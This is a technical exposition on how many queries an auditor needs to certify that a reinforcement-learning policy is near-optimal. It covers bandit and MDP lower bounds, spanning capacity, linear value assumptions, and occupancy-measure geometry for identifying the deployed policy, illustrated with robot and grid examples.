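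Lee and colleagues show that the √d rate is also possible for many other feature distributions, although their general method needs a number of samples exponential in 1/ε. They also give a practical algorithm that estimates an upper bound on V* from on the order of √d/ε² samples. Certification requires an upper bound, but this one can exceed V* by a factor of order √log K when the features are not normal. An auditor using it might therefore be unable to certify a near-optimal policy.

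These savings require the auditor to know how the features vary together, or to have enough contexts without rewards to estimate this. The features must also vary in every direction. Lee and colleagues prove that without this last condition, estimating V* can again take order d/ε² samples. Their results cover only one-step decisions.

### Environments with many states

In a larger environment, the better action may be hidden in any state. Jamieson's rate for a generative model, |S||A|H³/ε² calls with values from 0 to H, converts to the 0-to-1 scale by replacing ε with Hε:

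|S||A|H³ / (Hε)² = |S||A|H/ε²

Measuring one policy's return by random stopping takes on the order of H/ε² steps. Allowing for every alternative therefore multiplies the number of queries by about |S||A|, just as it multiplied the number by K in the bandit. For H = 10 and ε = 0.05, H/ε² is 4,000. If the robot with 30 on-off sensors has two actions, it has over two billion state-action pairs, so |S||A|H/ε² is about 9 trillion calls, compared with 7,380 steps to measure the return.

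The factor H³ comes from another two-world comparison. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, which happens with probability 1/H at each step. On the 0-to-H scale, changing that probability by Δ changes the value by order H²Δ, so to detect a difference of ε in value, the auditor has to detect a Δ of order ε/H². The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one observation is of order HΔ², or ε²/H³, so the test takes order H³/ε² observations. If any of the |S||A| pairs might have the lower breakdown probability, the auditor has to repeat the test for each.

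A simple method reaches this rate. The auditor samples every state-action pair equally often, builds a model from the observed frequencies, and computes the best value in that model by dynamic programming. Although near-optimality is a claim about every policy, the auditor only needs to estimate the optimal values accurately. Jamieson's simplest analysis guarantees accurate values for all policies at once, with a number of calls proportional to |S|²|A|. Guaranteeing accuracy only for the optimal values reduces this to |S||A|.

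Jamieson states the lower bound for estimating the optimal value of every state-action pair. An audit needs only V* from the starting state, but the factor |S||A| can remain. Suppose the robot can drive from the dock to any of |S| aisles through a few junctions, and each action available there earns its own average reward for the rest of the run. Each combination of aisle and action is then like a bandit arm, so by the proof above, the audit needs on the order of |S||A|/ε² samples.

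An auditor who can only observe full runs can get an upper bound on V* by training a policy. Dann and colleagues use a learner that estimates the value of each state-action pair, adds a margin for sampling error, and works backwards, taking the highest result in each state. With high probability, the resulting value at the start is at least V*. The learner follows the actions that gave the highest results and uses the same data to put a lower bound on its own policy's return. Once the two bounds are within ε of each other, the upper bound is within ε of V*, and the auditor can compare the delivered policy with it. This takes order |S||A|H²/ε² + |S|²|A|H³/ε episodes on the 0-to-H scale, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each episode has H steps, so the first term again corresponds to |S||A|H³/ε² steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives a higher requirement, of order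 |S||A|H³/ε² episodes, if the rewards and transitions can change from step to step within an episode.

### Evaluation, best value and best policy compared

Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*, study three tasks in the same environment: estimating a given policy's value, estimating the best value, and finding a near-optimal policy. At each step, the environment draws a random context that the policy receives before acting but cannot influence. In Tetris, for instance, the board is the state and the next piece is the context. The learner knows the rewards and can take some samples in advance and more when asked about a particular state and context. Values range from 0 to H.

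When the learner knows how each action changes the state in each context, and only the distribution of contexts is unknown, all three tasks take order H³/ε² samples. Pla and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions doesn't affect this rate, because the learner can work out the consequences of every action in every state from each sampled context, so it doesn't have to try actions separately to find a better one.

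When the transitions are also unknown, the guarantees differ. Here |S| counts the states without the contexts, and the table omits logarithmic factors.

| Task | Samples in advance | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a given policy | \|S\|H³/ε² | H²/ε² |
| Best value | \|S\|²\|A\|H⁴/ε² | \|A\|H²/ε² |
| Near-optimal policy | \|S\|²\|A\|H⁴/ε² | \|A\|H³/ε² |

With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.5 on this scale, the formulas give 400,000 advance samples for evaluating a policy and 4 billion for estimating the best value. Both figures are guarantees for particular algorithms, so the true difference may be smaller than 10,000-fold. Pla and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for policy evaluation, provided the number of advance samples does not depend on the number of contexts. They leave open how many advance samples the other two tasks require.

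The best value is harder to estimate partly because the maximum of noisy estimates is biased upward. If ten actions have the same value and the auditor estimates each with a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.08 too high on average. With a margin of 0.05, the auditor would often reject an optimal policy. Pla and colleagues reduce the bias by combining many estimates from small batches of samples with a few corrections from large ones.

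Their results also show that estimating the best value can take fewer samples per question than finding a near-optimal policy. Under the same condition on advance samples, they prove that finding the policy requires order H³/ε² samples per question even with two states and two actions, whereas H²/ε² is enough to estimate the best value. The policy's choices have to be more accurate because a policy that sometimes picks the wrong action can lose value at every later step.

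### Refuting a claim and confirming it

Finding one much better policy is enough to refute a claim of near-optimality, but confirming the claim requires ruling out every such policy. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculate the difference in the number of queries for bandits. They test whether the lowest of K means is below a threshold, and the same mathematics applies to testing whether the highest is above one.

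Suppose the auditor knows that the delivered action is worth 0.5, so with ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.55. If one alternative is worth 0.6, the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is about 520 samples, all from that alternative. If all 999 alternatives are worth 0.5, the bound is about 527 samples for each, or 527,000 in total. This is more than the 130,000 above because the auditor now has to rule out values just above 0.55, not only 0.6. Poor alternatives take far fewer samples to rule out. If all 999 were worth 0.2, the bound would be about 10,300 samples in total.

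The figure of 520 assumes the auditor knows which actions to sample. Kaufmann and colleagues show that any test that treats all actions alike must sample every action, even if the claim is false. If only one of 1,000 actions is better, finding it takes on the order of K/ε² samples. If 100 are better, the corresponding formula from Katz-Samuels and Jamieson gives K/(100ε²), or 4,000.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a sampling rule, Murphy Sampling, for an auditor who does not know whether the claim is true. Before each sample, the auditor draws a plausible value for every action, given the data so far and the assumption that the claim is false, and then samples the action with the highest drawn value. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the share of samples going to each action approaches the best possible share whether or not the claim is true.

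An auditor needs the fewest queries to refute a claim of near-optimality when somebody else, such as a competing supplier, names the better policy. The auditor can then run both policies and compare their returns, and the number of queries this takes does not depend on the number of states. No equally short test can confirm the claim unless the developer supplies a proof that the auditor can check.

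### When the reward has a known ceiling

Confirmation takes few queries if the auditor already knows an upper bound on V* and the policy's value is close to it. Suppose each run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so V* cannot exceed 1. A policy that succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time is then within 0.05 of optimal, however many alternatives there are. If the policy succeeds in 59 runs out of 59, the auditor can certify that it is within 0.05 of optimal at δ = 0.05, because a policy with a success rate below 95 per cent would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. The hidden-action proof does not apply, because no alternative can be 0.1 better than a policy whose value is already 0.95.

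In the warehouse, the ceiling of 0.474 is too far above the go-left controller's return of 0.379 to show that the controller is near-optimal. If parcels from the left aisle earned 0.98 instead of 0.8, the controller's return would be 0.464, within the 0.01 margin of the ceiling. An auditor who knew that return could then certify the controller without examining any alternatives. But in many tasks, even the best policy falls well below the ceiling. If a fifth of the parcels are missing whatever the robot does, an optimal controller succeeds in only 80 per cent of runs, and the auditor has to examine the alternatives to show that none does better.

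## Why certification can take exponentially many queries when the policy class is simple

Ruling out every alternative takes a number of queries proportional to the number of state-action pairs, which is impractical for a robot with a billion states. An auditor could compare the delivered policy only with a restricted class Π of alternatives, such as all rules with a few adjustable numbers, but this often doesn't reduce the number of queries. Restricting the class is the usual remedy for classifiers, because the number of examples needed then depends on the complexity of the class and not on the number of possible inputs. Unless otherwise stated, episodes in this section last H steps and values lie between 0 and 1.

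### A tree with one better leaf

Suppose an episode consists of H decisions with A actions each, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The states form a tree with A^H leaves, and only the leaves give reward. The delivered policy always takes the first action. In the plain environment, every leaf gives a reward of 0.5, so this policy is optimal. In an altered environment, one other leaf gives a reward of 1, so the policy's return is 0.5 below optimal. The auditor knows where every action leads but does not know whether a better leaf exists.

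Consider an auditor with a fixed rule who tries n leaves, including the delivered policy's own. In the plain environment every answer is 0.5, so the auditor works through a fixed list of leaves and reaches a fixed verdict. If that verdict is "not near-optimal", the auditor is certain to be wrong in the plain environment. If it is "near-optimal", the auditor reaches the same verdict in every altered environment whose better leaf is missing from the list. When the better leaf is equally likely to be any of the A^H − 1 candidates, the probability of missing it is 1 − (n − 1)/(A^H − 1), which is at least 1 − n/A^H. In both cases,

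Pr(wrong in the plain environment) + Pr(wrong in an altered one) ≥ 1 − n/A^H

An auditor who makes random choices is a mixture of fixed rules, so the same bound applies.

With A = 2 and H = 40, the tree has about 1.1 trillion leaves. After a billion tries, the auditor's two error probabilities still add up to at least 0.999, compared with 1 for an auditor who approves every policy without making any queries. Reducing each error probability to 5 per cent takes about 990 billion tries, or 31 years at a thousand tries a second.

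A generative model does not help, because only the rewards at the leaves are unknown. Adapting to earlier results made the combination lock easy, but it does not help in the tree, because the auditor learns nothing about any action until the last step.

The rewards can also be random. If ordinary leaves give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and the better leaf gives 1 with probability 1/2 + 2ε, the tree is a bandit with A^H arms, and the K-action proof shows that certification takes on the order of A^H/ε² runs. For A = 2, H = 40 and ε = 0.05, A^H/ε² is about 440 trillion.

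The corresponding published bounds are about learning. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) state in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* that learning can take order A^H samples even when the learner's set of candidate functions is small enough to make supervised learning easy. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) state in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* that, for some policy classes, finding a policy within ε of the best in the class takes order min{A^H, |Π|, |S|A}/ε² queries, where |Π| is the size of the class.

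### Why a bound on learning may not apply to auditing

A lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn a good policy does not automatically apply to auditing, because an auditor already has a policy and only has to judge it.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which finding a near-optimal policy takes far more runs than checking one. In its binary tree, exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Finding a policy within 1/2 of the best takes order 2^H runs. But an auditor who knows that one leaf gives a reward of 1 also knows that V* = 1, and can then tell from a single run whether the delivered policy is near-optimal.

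The tree with rewards of 0.5 gives a bound on auditing because it includes the plain environment. The delivered policy is optimal there and falls short of optimal in the altered environments, but its reward is the same in all of them, so running it doesn't reveal which one it is in. Turning another bound on learning into a bound on auditing requires a similar plain environment. It must satisfy the same assumptions as the hard environments and give the same answers to nearly all queries, and the delivered policy must be near-optimal in it.

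Upper bounds for learning carry over to auditing without this check. An auditor can run the learning algorithm and compare the resulting policy with the delivered one. The comparison takes on the order of 1/ε² further runs, so auditing never takes many more queries than learning.

### Small classes, threshold rules and linear policies

If the class is small, the auditor can run each policy on the order of 1/ε² times, up to a logarithmic factor. This is practical for a hundred policies but not for 2⁴⁰.

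By Hoeffding's inequality, 6,283 labelled examples are enough to estimate the error rates of 2⁴⁰ classifiers, all to within 0.05, with 95 per cent probability, because each example tests every classifier. But a run in an environment tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. An auditor who acts at random in the tree matches a given policy about once in A^H runs, and Jia and colleagues note that the classical method based on such runs needs on the order of A^H log|Π|/ε² runs.

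The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of the complexity of a policy class with two actions. It is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. A class of classifiers is learnable from examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Certifying a policy can take exponentially many queries even when the policy class has VC dimension 1. Suppose each state is labeled with a number x, and each policy goes right if x is below a threshold θ and left otherwise. The VC dimension is 1 because no such policy goes left at the smaller of two numbers and right at the larger. The states of a three-decision tree can be numbered as in a binary search, with 4 at the top, 2 and 6 below it, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 at the bottom. A policy with θ = 4.5 then goes right at 4, left at 6 and left at 5. The thresholds 0.5,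 1.5 and so on up to 7.5 lead to eight different leaves. The same numbering works for a tree of any depth H, so changing θ alone is enough to reach all 2^H leaves.

This construction comes from *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Gene Li's doctoral thesis. It gives a bound on auditing as well as learning, because the delivered policy can be the one with θ = 0.5, which always goes left. The class also contains an optimal policy whichever leaf has the highest reward, so knowing this does not reduce the number of queries the audit takes.

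A threshold rule is a simple linear policy, which takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. In a deep tree, however, the numbers are so close together relative to their range that a tiny change in θ changes the policy. In supervised learning, a learner can need far fewer examples when they lie well away from the boundary between classes. Du and colleagues test whether such a margin also helps with policies. In their environments, a linear function of d features scores the best action in every state above the alternative by a fixed margin, and choosing the wrong action lowers the value by at least 1/(2 min{H, d}). Finding a policy within 1/4 of the best with probability 0.9 still takes on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} runs, even if the learner knows all the transitions.

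This result also extends to auditing. Du and colleagues start from a tree in which the first action is uniquely best in every state, then create each hard environment by changing the reward at one leaf to 1. The policy that always takes the first action is optimal in the original tree, and it earns the same reward if the changed leaf is one it does not reach. In the changed trees, it must fall short of optimal by more than 1/4, because otherwise a learner could return it without making any queries.

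### Spanning capacity

Since a class with a VC dimension of 1 can be exponentially expensive to audit, a different measure of complexity is needed. Jia and colleagues propose the spanning capacity, which they calculate as follows:

1. Take any environment with deterministic transitions and rewards and the given states, actions and horizon.
2. For each step h, count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in Π reaches at that step.
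3. Take the largest count over all steps and all such environments.

As a formula,

C(Π) = max over M and h of the number of pairs (s, a) that some π in Π reaches at step h in M

where M ranges over the deterministic environments. The result depends only on the class, not on the environment that the auditor actually faces. It is never more than A^H, |Π| or |S|A.

| Policy class | Spanning capacity |
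|---|---|
| Any class in a one-step problem | at most A |
| All deterministic policies on \|S\| states | at most min{A^H, \|S\|A} |
| Two actions, with one exceptional state | H + 1 |
| Two actions, with up to ℓ exceptional states | order H^ℓ |
| Linear policies with two features and two actions, in a large state space | 2^H |

A policy with one exceptional state takes the usual action everywhere else. In a deterministic environment, each such policy follows the same path until it reaches its exceptional state. It can leave the path at any of H states, and afterwards it takes only usual actions. The whole class can therefore reach at most H + 1 state-action pairs at the last step, even if it contains billions of policies.

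With a generative model, learning takes at least on the order of C(Π)/ε² queries. Jia and colleagues prove this with a deterministic environment in which the policies in Π can reach C(Π) state-action pairs at some step, and they attach random rewards to those pairs. Each run visits only one of the pairs at that step, so the problem is a bandit with C(Π) arms. The bound also applies to auditing, because the auditor must distinguish an environment where all the pairs have the same expected reward from one where a pair that the delivered policy does not visit has a slightly higher expected reward.

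The upper bound comes from a modified version of the trajectory-tree method, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999. The auditor draws one next state and one reward for each state-action pair that some policy in Π can reach, and then treats these draws as fixed. This produces a random deterministic environment with at most H × C(Π) pairs. The auditor can work out how much every policy in the class earns in it without further queries, and each result is an unbiased estimate of that policy's true value. Averaging over enough trees estimates all the values to within ε/2 at once, with a total number of calls of order

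H × C(Π) × log(|Π|/δ)/ε²

Suppose H = 40, there are 2³⁰ possible states at each step, and ε = δ = 0.05. The class with one exceptional state has 43 billion members and a spanning capacity of 41. The auditor needs about 22,500 trees with at most 1,640 pairs each, or 37 million calls in total. Sampling every state-action pair just once would take over 80 billion calls.

The highest estimate is an upper bound on the value of any policy in the class. If the class contains no near-optimal policy, V* may be higher, so the auditor can certify only that the delivered policy is close to the best in the class.

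Spanning capacity is also a worst case over environments, and the actual environment may be easier to explore. Coverability is one measure of this. For each step, it sums the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches each state-action pair, and it takes the largest of these sums. Spanning capacity equals the highest coverability that any environment can have. Even when the actual coverability is low, learning can take exponentially many queries. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes a class of 2^H policies and a set of environments with a coverability of only 2. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class within 1/8 of the best in these environments needs a number of generative-model calls exponential in H.

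This last result does not directly extend to auditing. The best policy in these environments earns 1, so an auditor who knew this could check the delivered policy by running it. No one has proved whether auditing can also be exponentially hard at low coverability.

### What changes when the auditor can only observe full runs

An auditor who can only observe full runs may never see the same state twice. Jia and colleagues show that in this setting, a small spanning capacity is not enough to keep the number of queries small.

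The hard environments each contain 2^(2H) combination locks, and every run begins in a lock drawn at random. In a fraction ε of the locks, following a secret policy π* to the end earns a reward with probability 3/4. Any other behaviour in these locks, and any behaviour in the remaining locks, earns it with probability 1/2. The states have random labels, so a single visit does not reveal whether an action was right. For H = 40 there are about 10²⁴ locks, and the learner will almost certainly never see the same one twice.

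For a parameter ℓ between 2 and H with 1/ε^ℓ at most 2^H, Jia and colleagues construct a policy class whose spanning capacity is at most order H^(4ℓ+2). Finding a policy within ε of the best in this class takes at least order min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)} runs. If ℓ = √H and ε = 2^(−√H), the number of runs is exponential in H, but the logarithms of the spanning capacity and 1/ε grow no faster than √H, apart from a logarithmic factor. So no polynomial in H, the spanning capacity and 1/ε can bound the number of runs.

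This bound has also not been proved for auditing. A natural plain environment to compare with the hard one is one where every lock pays with probability 1/2 whatever the policy does. But if the delivered policy agrees with π* all the way through some of the special locks, it earns more in the hard environment than in the plain one, so running it could help distinguish them. An auditing proof would have to limit this agreement.

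If the transitions are deterministic, Jia and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are the same for full runs as for a generative model. For random transitions, they identify a further condition, the sunflower property, that makes full runs sufficient. A class is a (K, D)-sunflower if it has K core policies and, for each policy π in the class, a set of at most D special states that meet the following requirement. Any part of a run that π could produce must either be producible by a core policy or pass through one of π's special states after the part's first state.

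The learner collects runs from randomly chosen core policies and reweights them to estimate the value of every policy in the class. The weights stay manageable because there are only K core policies. Runs through special states need separate treatment. If π rarely reaches its special states, ignoring those runs causes only a small error. If it often reaches some of them, there are at most D to deal with, and the learner can start its estimates from those states. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, takes order

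K² × log(|Π|/δ) × (1/ε² + H × D⁶ × C(Π)/ε⁴)

runs, apart from further logarithmic factors. This upper bound also applies to an auditor who compares the delivered policy with the best in the class.

The class with one exceptional state needs H + 1 core policies. One always takes the usual action, and each of the others takes the exceptional action at one particular step, whatever the state. Every run of a policy in the class matches a run of one of these core policies, so no special states are needed. Jia and colleagues show that on the order of H³/ε² runs are enough for this class, ignoring logarithmic factors. For H = 40 and ε = 0.05, H³/ε² is about 26 million.

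Jia and colleagues also prove that neither a small spanning capacity nor the sunflower property with small K and D is enough on its own. They leave open whether some single condition is both necessary and sufficient for learning from full runs.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* also considers a learner that can start runs from a distribution that covers the states well. This access is stronger than full runs but different from a generative model. If the class need not contain an optimal policy, no algorithm with this access can guarantee that the number of runs it needs will be polynomial in the usual measures of coverage. A local simulator is not enough either, because the low-coverability result above holds even for a generative model.

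Combining saved checkpoints with a varied set of starting states can help an auditor. The thesis gives an algorithm that uses both, for environments in which a few hidden states produce many different observations, such as many camera images of the same aisle. If the class contains an optimal policy, the number of runs is polynomial in the coverage measure, the horizon, the number of actions, log|Π| and 1/ε. It remains open whether the starting distribution alone would be enough under the same condition.

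The auditor may instead be able to query an expert, who reports the expected return from taking a given action and then following the expert's own policy. The thesis proves that when the expert's policy is outside the class, learning the best policy in the class can take a number of queries at least proportional to the spanning capacity. This bound does not apply to the value question if the expert is optimal and the starting state is fixed, because the auditor can ask about each of the A actions in that state, and the highest answer is V*.

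### When values are linear in known features

Assumptions about values can reduce the number of queries more than assumptions about policies can. If the action-values of every policy are weighted sums of d known features, the learner can use a generative model to work backwards from the last step.

At each step, the learner has already chosen its policy for all later steps. It takes actions with varied features, follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode, and fits the d weights to the observed returns. By a classical result on the design of experiments, a good choice of state-action pairs gives an error of about η everywhere after order d/η² such runs. This ignores logarithmic factors, including one in the number of state-action pairs. The learner then chooses the action with the highest fitted value in each state, which loses at most 2η per step and 2Hη over the whole episode. Setting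 η = ε/(2H) keeps the total loss below ε. Each run takes up to H queries, and the learner repeats the procedure for H steps, so the total is of order

(d/η²) × H × H = 4dH⁴/ε²

For d = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.05, dH⁴/ε² is 400 million, while the tabular formula gives about 9 trillion for the robot with 30 on-off sensors. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. Unlike the exponential bounds for logs with linear features, this result applies when the learner can choose where to start each run and which policy to follow from there.

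The argument fails if only the optimal action-values are linear. The learner's policy for later steps may be slightly suboptimal, so the returns the learner measures may not be linear in the features. The fitted weights can then give badly wrong values in other states.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that any method, even with a generative model, can need exponentially many queries to find a good action in a given state. The number of queries is at least the smaller of two quantities, one exponential in d and the other of order 2^H. For discounted problems, it is exponential in d.

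The construction uses the fact that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, about six million randomly chosen directions can have pairwise inner products that are all at most 0.25. Each direction gives the features of one action, and the secret weights point along one of them, so one action per state is better than the rest. The difference in expected reward is exponentially small at the last step and grows at each earlier step. The planner must therefore either search a huge number of actions or detect a tiny difference between random rewards. The rewards must be random, because Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a learner with linear optimal values makes at most d suboptimal choices when both rewards and transitions are deterministic.

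Weisz and colleagues' bound applies to a planner that must return a good action. If all the hard environments had the same V*, an auditor who knew this would only need to measure the delivered policy's return. A proof for auditing would need a plain environment that also has linear optimal values and produces nearly the same query results as the hard ones. No one has proved whether such an environment exists.

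The polynomial result for all policies also depends on how closely the values fit the linear form. Du and colleagues give the states of the one-leaf tree nearly perpendicular features, which makes the action-values of every policy approximately linear. When the permitted approximation error is of order √(H/d), finding a policy within 1/2 of the best still takes exponentially many runs. Auditing does too, because a tree with no rewards can serve as the plain environment. All its values are zero, so they are exactly linear and every policy is optimal. A delivered policy that misses the rewarded leaf earns 0 in both trees, but it falls short of the best by 1 in the one-leaf tree.

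An auditor who wrongly assumes exact linearity could therefore approve a policy that earns no reward when another policy earns 1. Checking the assumption would also take exponentially many queries, since the auditor would have to find the rewarding leaf. An auditor who knows the size of the approximation error can account for it. According to Weisz and colleagues, polynomially many queries are enough to find a policy within about √d times that error of the best, but getting within a constant multiple of the error can take exponentially many. With 10,000 features and an error of 0.001, √d times the error is 0.1, twice the 0.05 margin used above.

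## Occupancy measures and the size of the near-optimal set

Once an auditor has established that a policy is near-optimal, there is still the identity question of which of the many near-optimal policies the supplier deployed. To answer it, the auditor needs a measure of how much two policies differ. A table of action probabilities describes a policy completely, but most of the table may cover states that the policy never reaches. The occupancy measure leaves those states out and has a simple geometry. Values in this section lie between 0 and 1.

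### The polytope of occupancy measures

A set of non-negative numbers d(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × μ(s) + γ × Σ d(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left-hand side is the share of time in s. On the right, the first term comes from the first step of the run, and the second comes from later steps, each reached from the state-action pair one step earlier. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive these flow equations and note that their non-negative solutions form a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in many dimensions.

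The value of a policy, Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a), is also linear in d. The near-optimal occupancy measures are therefore the points of the polytope that satisfy one more linear condition:

Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a) ≥ V* − ε

They form a slice of the polytope next to the face, edge or corner where the value is highest.

With two states and two actions, the polytope is small enough to draw. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in room A. At each step, it either cleans the room it is in or moves to the other room, B. Cleaning earns 0.9 in A and 1 in B, moving earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The flow equations are

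d(A, clean) + d(A, move) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [d(A, clean) + d(B, move)]

d(B, clean) + d(B, move) = 0.9 × [d(A, move) + d(B, clean)]

Two equations in four unknowns leave two free, say x = d(A, clean) and y = d(B, clean). Solving for the others gives

d(A, move) = (0.1 − 0.1x − 0.09y)/0.19

d(B, move) = (0.09 − 0.09x − 0.1y)/0.19

Since no share can be negative, the point (x, y) must lie in a triangle, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

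| Policy | x | y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A and clean | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Move to B and clean there | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Move back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value is 0.9x + y, so V* is 0.9 and every point on the side joining the first two corners is optimal. With ε = 0.09, the near-optimal set is a strip along that side, bounded by the line from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.81).

The value is nonlinear in the action probabilities. Suppose the robot always moves back to A from B. Its value is 0.9 if it always cleans in A and 0 if it always moves. If it tosses a fair coin in A, its value is 0.31 rather than the midpoint, 0.45, because it needs another step to return each time it leaves.

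Occupancy measures also contain much of what an auditor wants to know beyond return. For example, an auditor who knows the occupancy measure to within 0.1 in total variation knows, to within 0.1, the share of time a controller spends in the aisle where people work.

### States that the policy never reaches

An occupancy measure determines the policy's action probabilities in every state it visits:

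π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), summing over the actions a′

In a state the policy never visits, the ratio of occupancies that gives its action probabilities is zero divided by zero. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that two policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they agree in every state they visit, even if they differ elsewhere. A robot that stays in A may have learned either to clean in B or to leave B, and no audit based on occupancy measures can distinguish these two policies.

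The difference has no effect while the robot starts in A and stays there. But if its owner switches it on in B, the version that cleans there has a value of 1 and the version that leaves has 0.81. The same problem can arise whenever the deployed policy reaches states it did not reach in the audited environment, for example because someone moved a wall or gave the robot a longer job.

The auditor could change the audited environment so that some runs start in each state. Every state would then be reachable, and the occupancy measure would determine the whole policy. However, policy differences in rarely visited states would still have little effect on the occupancy measure. If 1 per cent of runs start in B, the occupancy measures of the two versions are only 0.01 apart in total variation, which is within the error of 1/H (0.1 here) allowed by Shihab and colleagues' version of the identity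 question.

### Covering, packing and capacity

A closed ball of radius r contains every occupancy measure within total variation distance r of its centre. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of such balls that together contain it. A packing is a collection of points in the set that are all more than a stated distance apart.

Shihab and colleagues use the covering number to define the size of the near-optimal set. For an audited class F, let D(F, ε) be the set of occupancy measures of the near-optimal policies in F. The occupancy Rashomon capacity is

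capacity(F, ε) = log₂ (covering number of D(F, ε) at radius 1/H)

The centres of the balls form the shortest list of answers that includes an acceptable one for every near-optimal policy in the class. The capacity is roughly the number of bits needed to pick an answer from that list. The number of queries needed to find the right answer also depends on how much information each query provides.

The radius 1/H equals 1 − γ, which is the weight of a run's first step in the occupancy measure. When H is 10, two policies can lie in the same ball even if one spends nearly a tenth of its time doing something dangerous that the other never does.

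Finding the exact covering number can be hard, but a packing gives a lower bound. Suppose the class contains M near-optimal policies whose occupancy measures are all more than 2/H apart. If two of them, d₁ and d₂, were in the same ball with centre c, the triangle inequality would give

TV(d₁, d₂) ≤ TV(d₁, c) + TV(c, d₂) ≤ 1/H + 1/H = 2/H

This contradicts the assumption, so each ball contains at most one of the M occupancy measures. Covering them takes at least M balls, so the capacity is at least log₂ M.

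Packings also give an upper bound. If a collection of near-optimal occupancy measures that are all more than 1/H apart is as large as possible, then every other near-optimal occupancy measure is within 1/H of a member, because otherwise it could be added. Balls of radius 1/H around the members therefore cover the whole set.

For the cleaning robot, the two optimal corners are 1 apart, and distances along the side between them are proportional to length. Five evenly spaced points on that side, including both corners, are 0.25 apart. This is more than 2/H = 0.2, so no ball of radius 0.1 contains two of them, and covering the optimal policies takes at least five balls. Five are enough because each ball can cover a fifth of the side. The capacity at ε = 0 is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

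### How the audited class changes the capacity

The figure of 2.3 is for the class of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. If the auditor knows that the supplier's training method produces only deterministic policies, the class has two optimal occupancy measures and a capacity of 1. Adding policies to a class cannot reduce its capacity, because any set of balls that covers the larger class also covers the smaller one.

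The capacity of the audited class can be much smaller than the capacity of the class of all policies. In the hard example by Shihab and colleagues, there are M branches, and each of the M audited policies departs from a common routine on a different one. For M = 1,024, the capacity of this class is 10. But a policy that departed on any other combination of branches would earn the same return, and different combinations also have occupancy measures more than 2/H apart. A class that included all 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations would therefore have a capacity of at least 1,024. An audit of about a thousand queries is exponential in a capacity of 10, but not in a capacity of 1,024 or more. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues state their exponential bound for the audited class and warn against restating it for all policies.

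A small class of candidate policies makes it easier to identify the deployed policy's occupancy measure, but only if the class includes the policy the supplier deployed. Otherwise, the auditor may confidently name the wrong occupancy measure.

### Why counting policies is not enough

A class with M near-optimal policies needs at most M balls, so its capacity is at most log₂ M. It can be lower when policies share an occupancy measure, as in the warehouse, or have very similar ones.

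Routes on a grid show the effect of similar occupancy measures. On a six-by-six grid, a shortest route between opposite corners has five moves right and five moves down, in any order. There are 252 such routes, and log₂ 252 is 7.98. Suppose each of the ten steps has a weight of 0.1 and H is 10. One route goes right along the edge and then down. Another turns down one column early, then moves right and follows the first route down. The two routes differ only in their fifth and sixth steps, so their occupancy measures are 0.2 apart. The packing in the proof requires distances greater than 2/H, which is also 0.2, so it cannot contain both routes. A policy that chooses between the routes by a fair coin toss where they separate has an occupancy measure 0.1 from each, so one ball centred there covers both.

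All 252 routes can share balls in this way. A route's ten moves form five consecutive pairs. At least one pair must contain a move in each direction, because otherwise the number of moves right would be even, and it is five. Swapping the moves in the first such pair gives a partner route at distance 0.2, and applying the same rule to the partner gives back the original route. The routes therefore form 126 couples, each of which fits in one ball. No ball can cover three routes, because no three routes are all within 0.2 of each other. The covering number is thus 126, and the capacity is 6.98.

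Counting routes overstates the capacity by only one bit here, and the same argument limits the error to one bit on larger grids when H is the route length. Shihab and colleagues can therefore use the logarithm of the number of routes to show that the capacity of grids grows with their size. The count would be more misleading at a coarser scale. In their enumeration of the six-by-six grid, 16 routes, including the edge route itself, are within 0.5 of the edge route.

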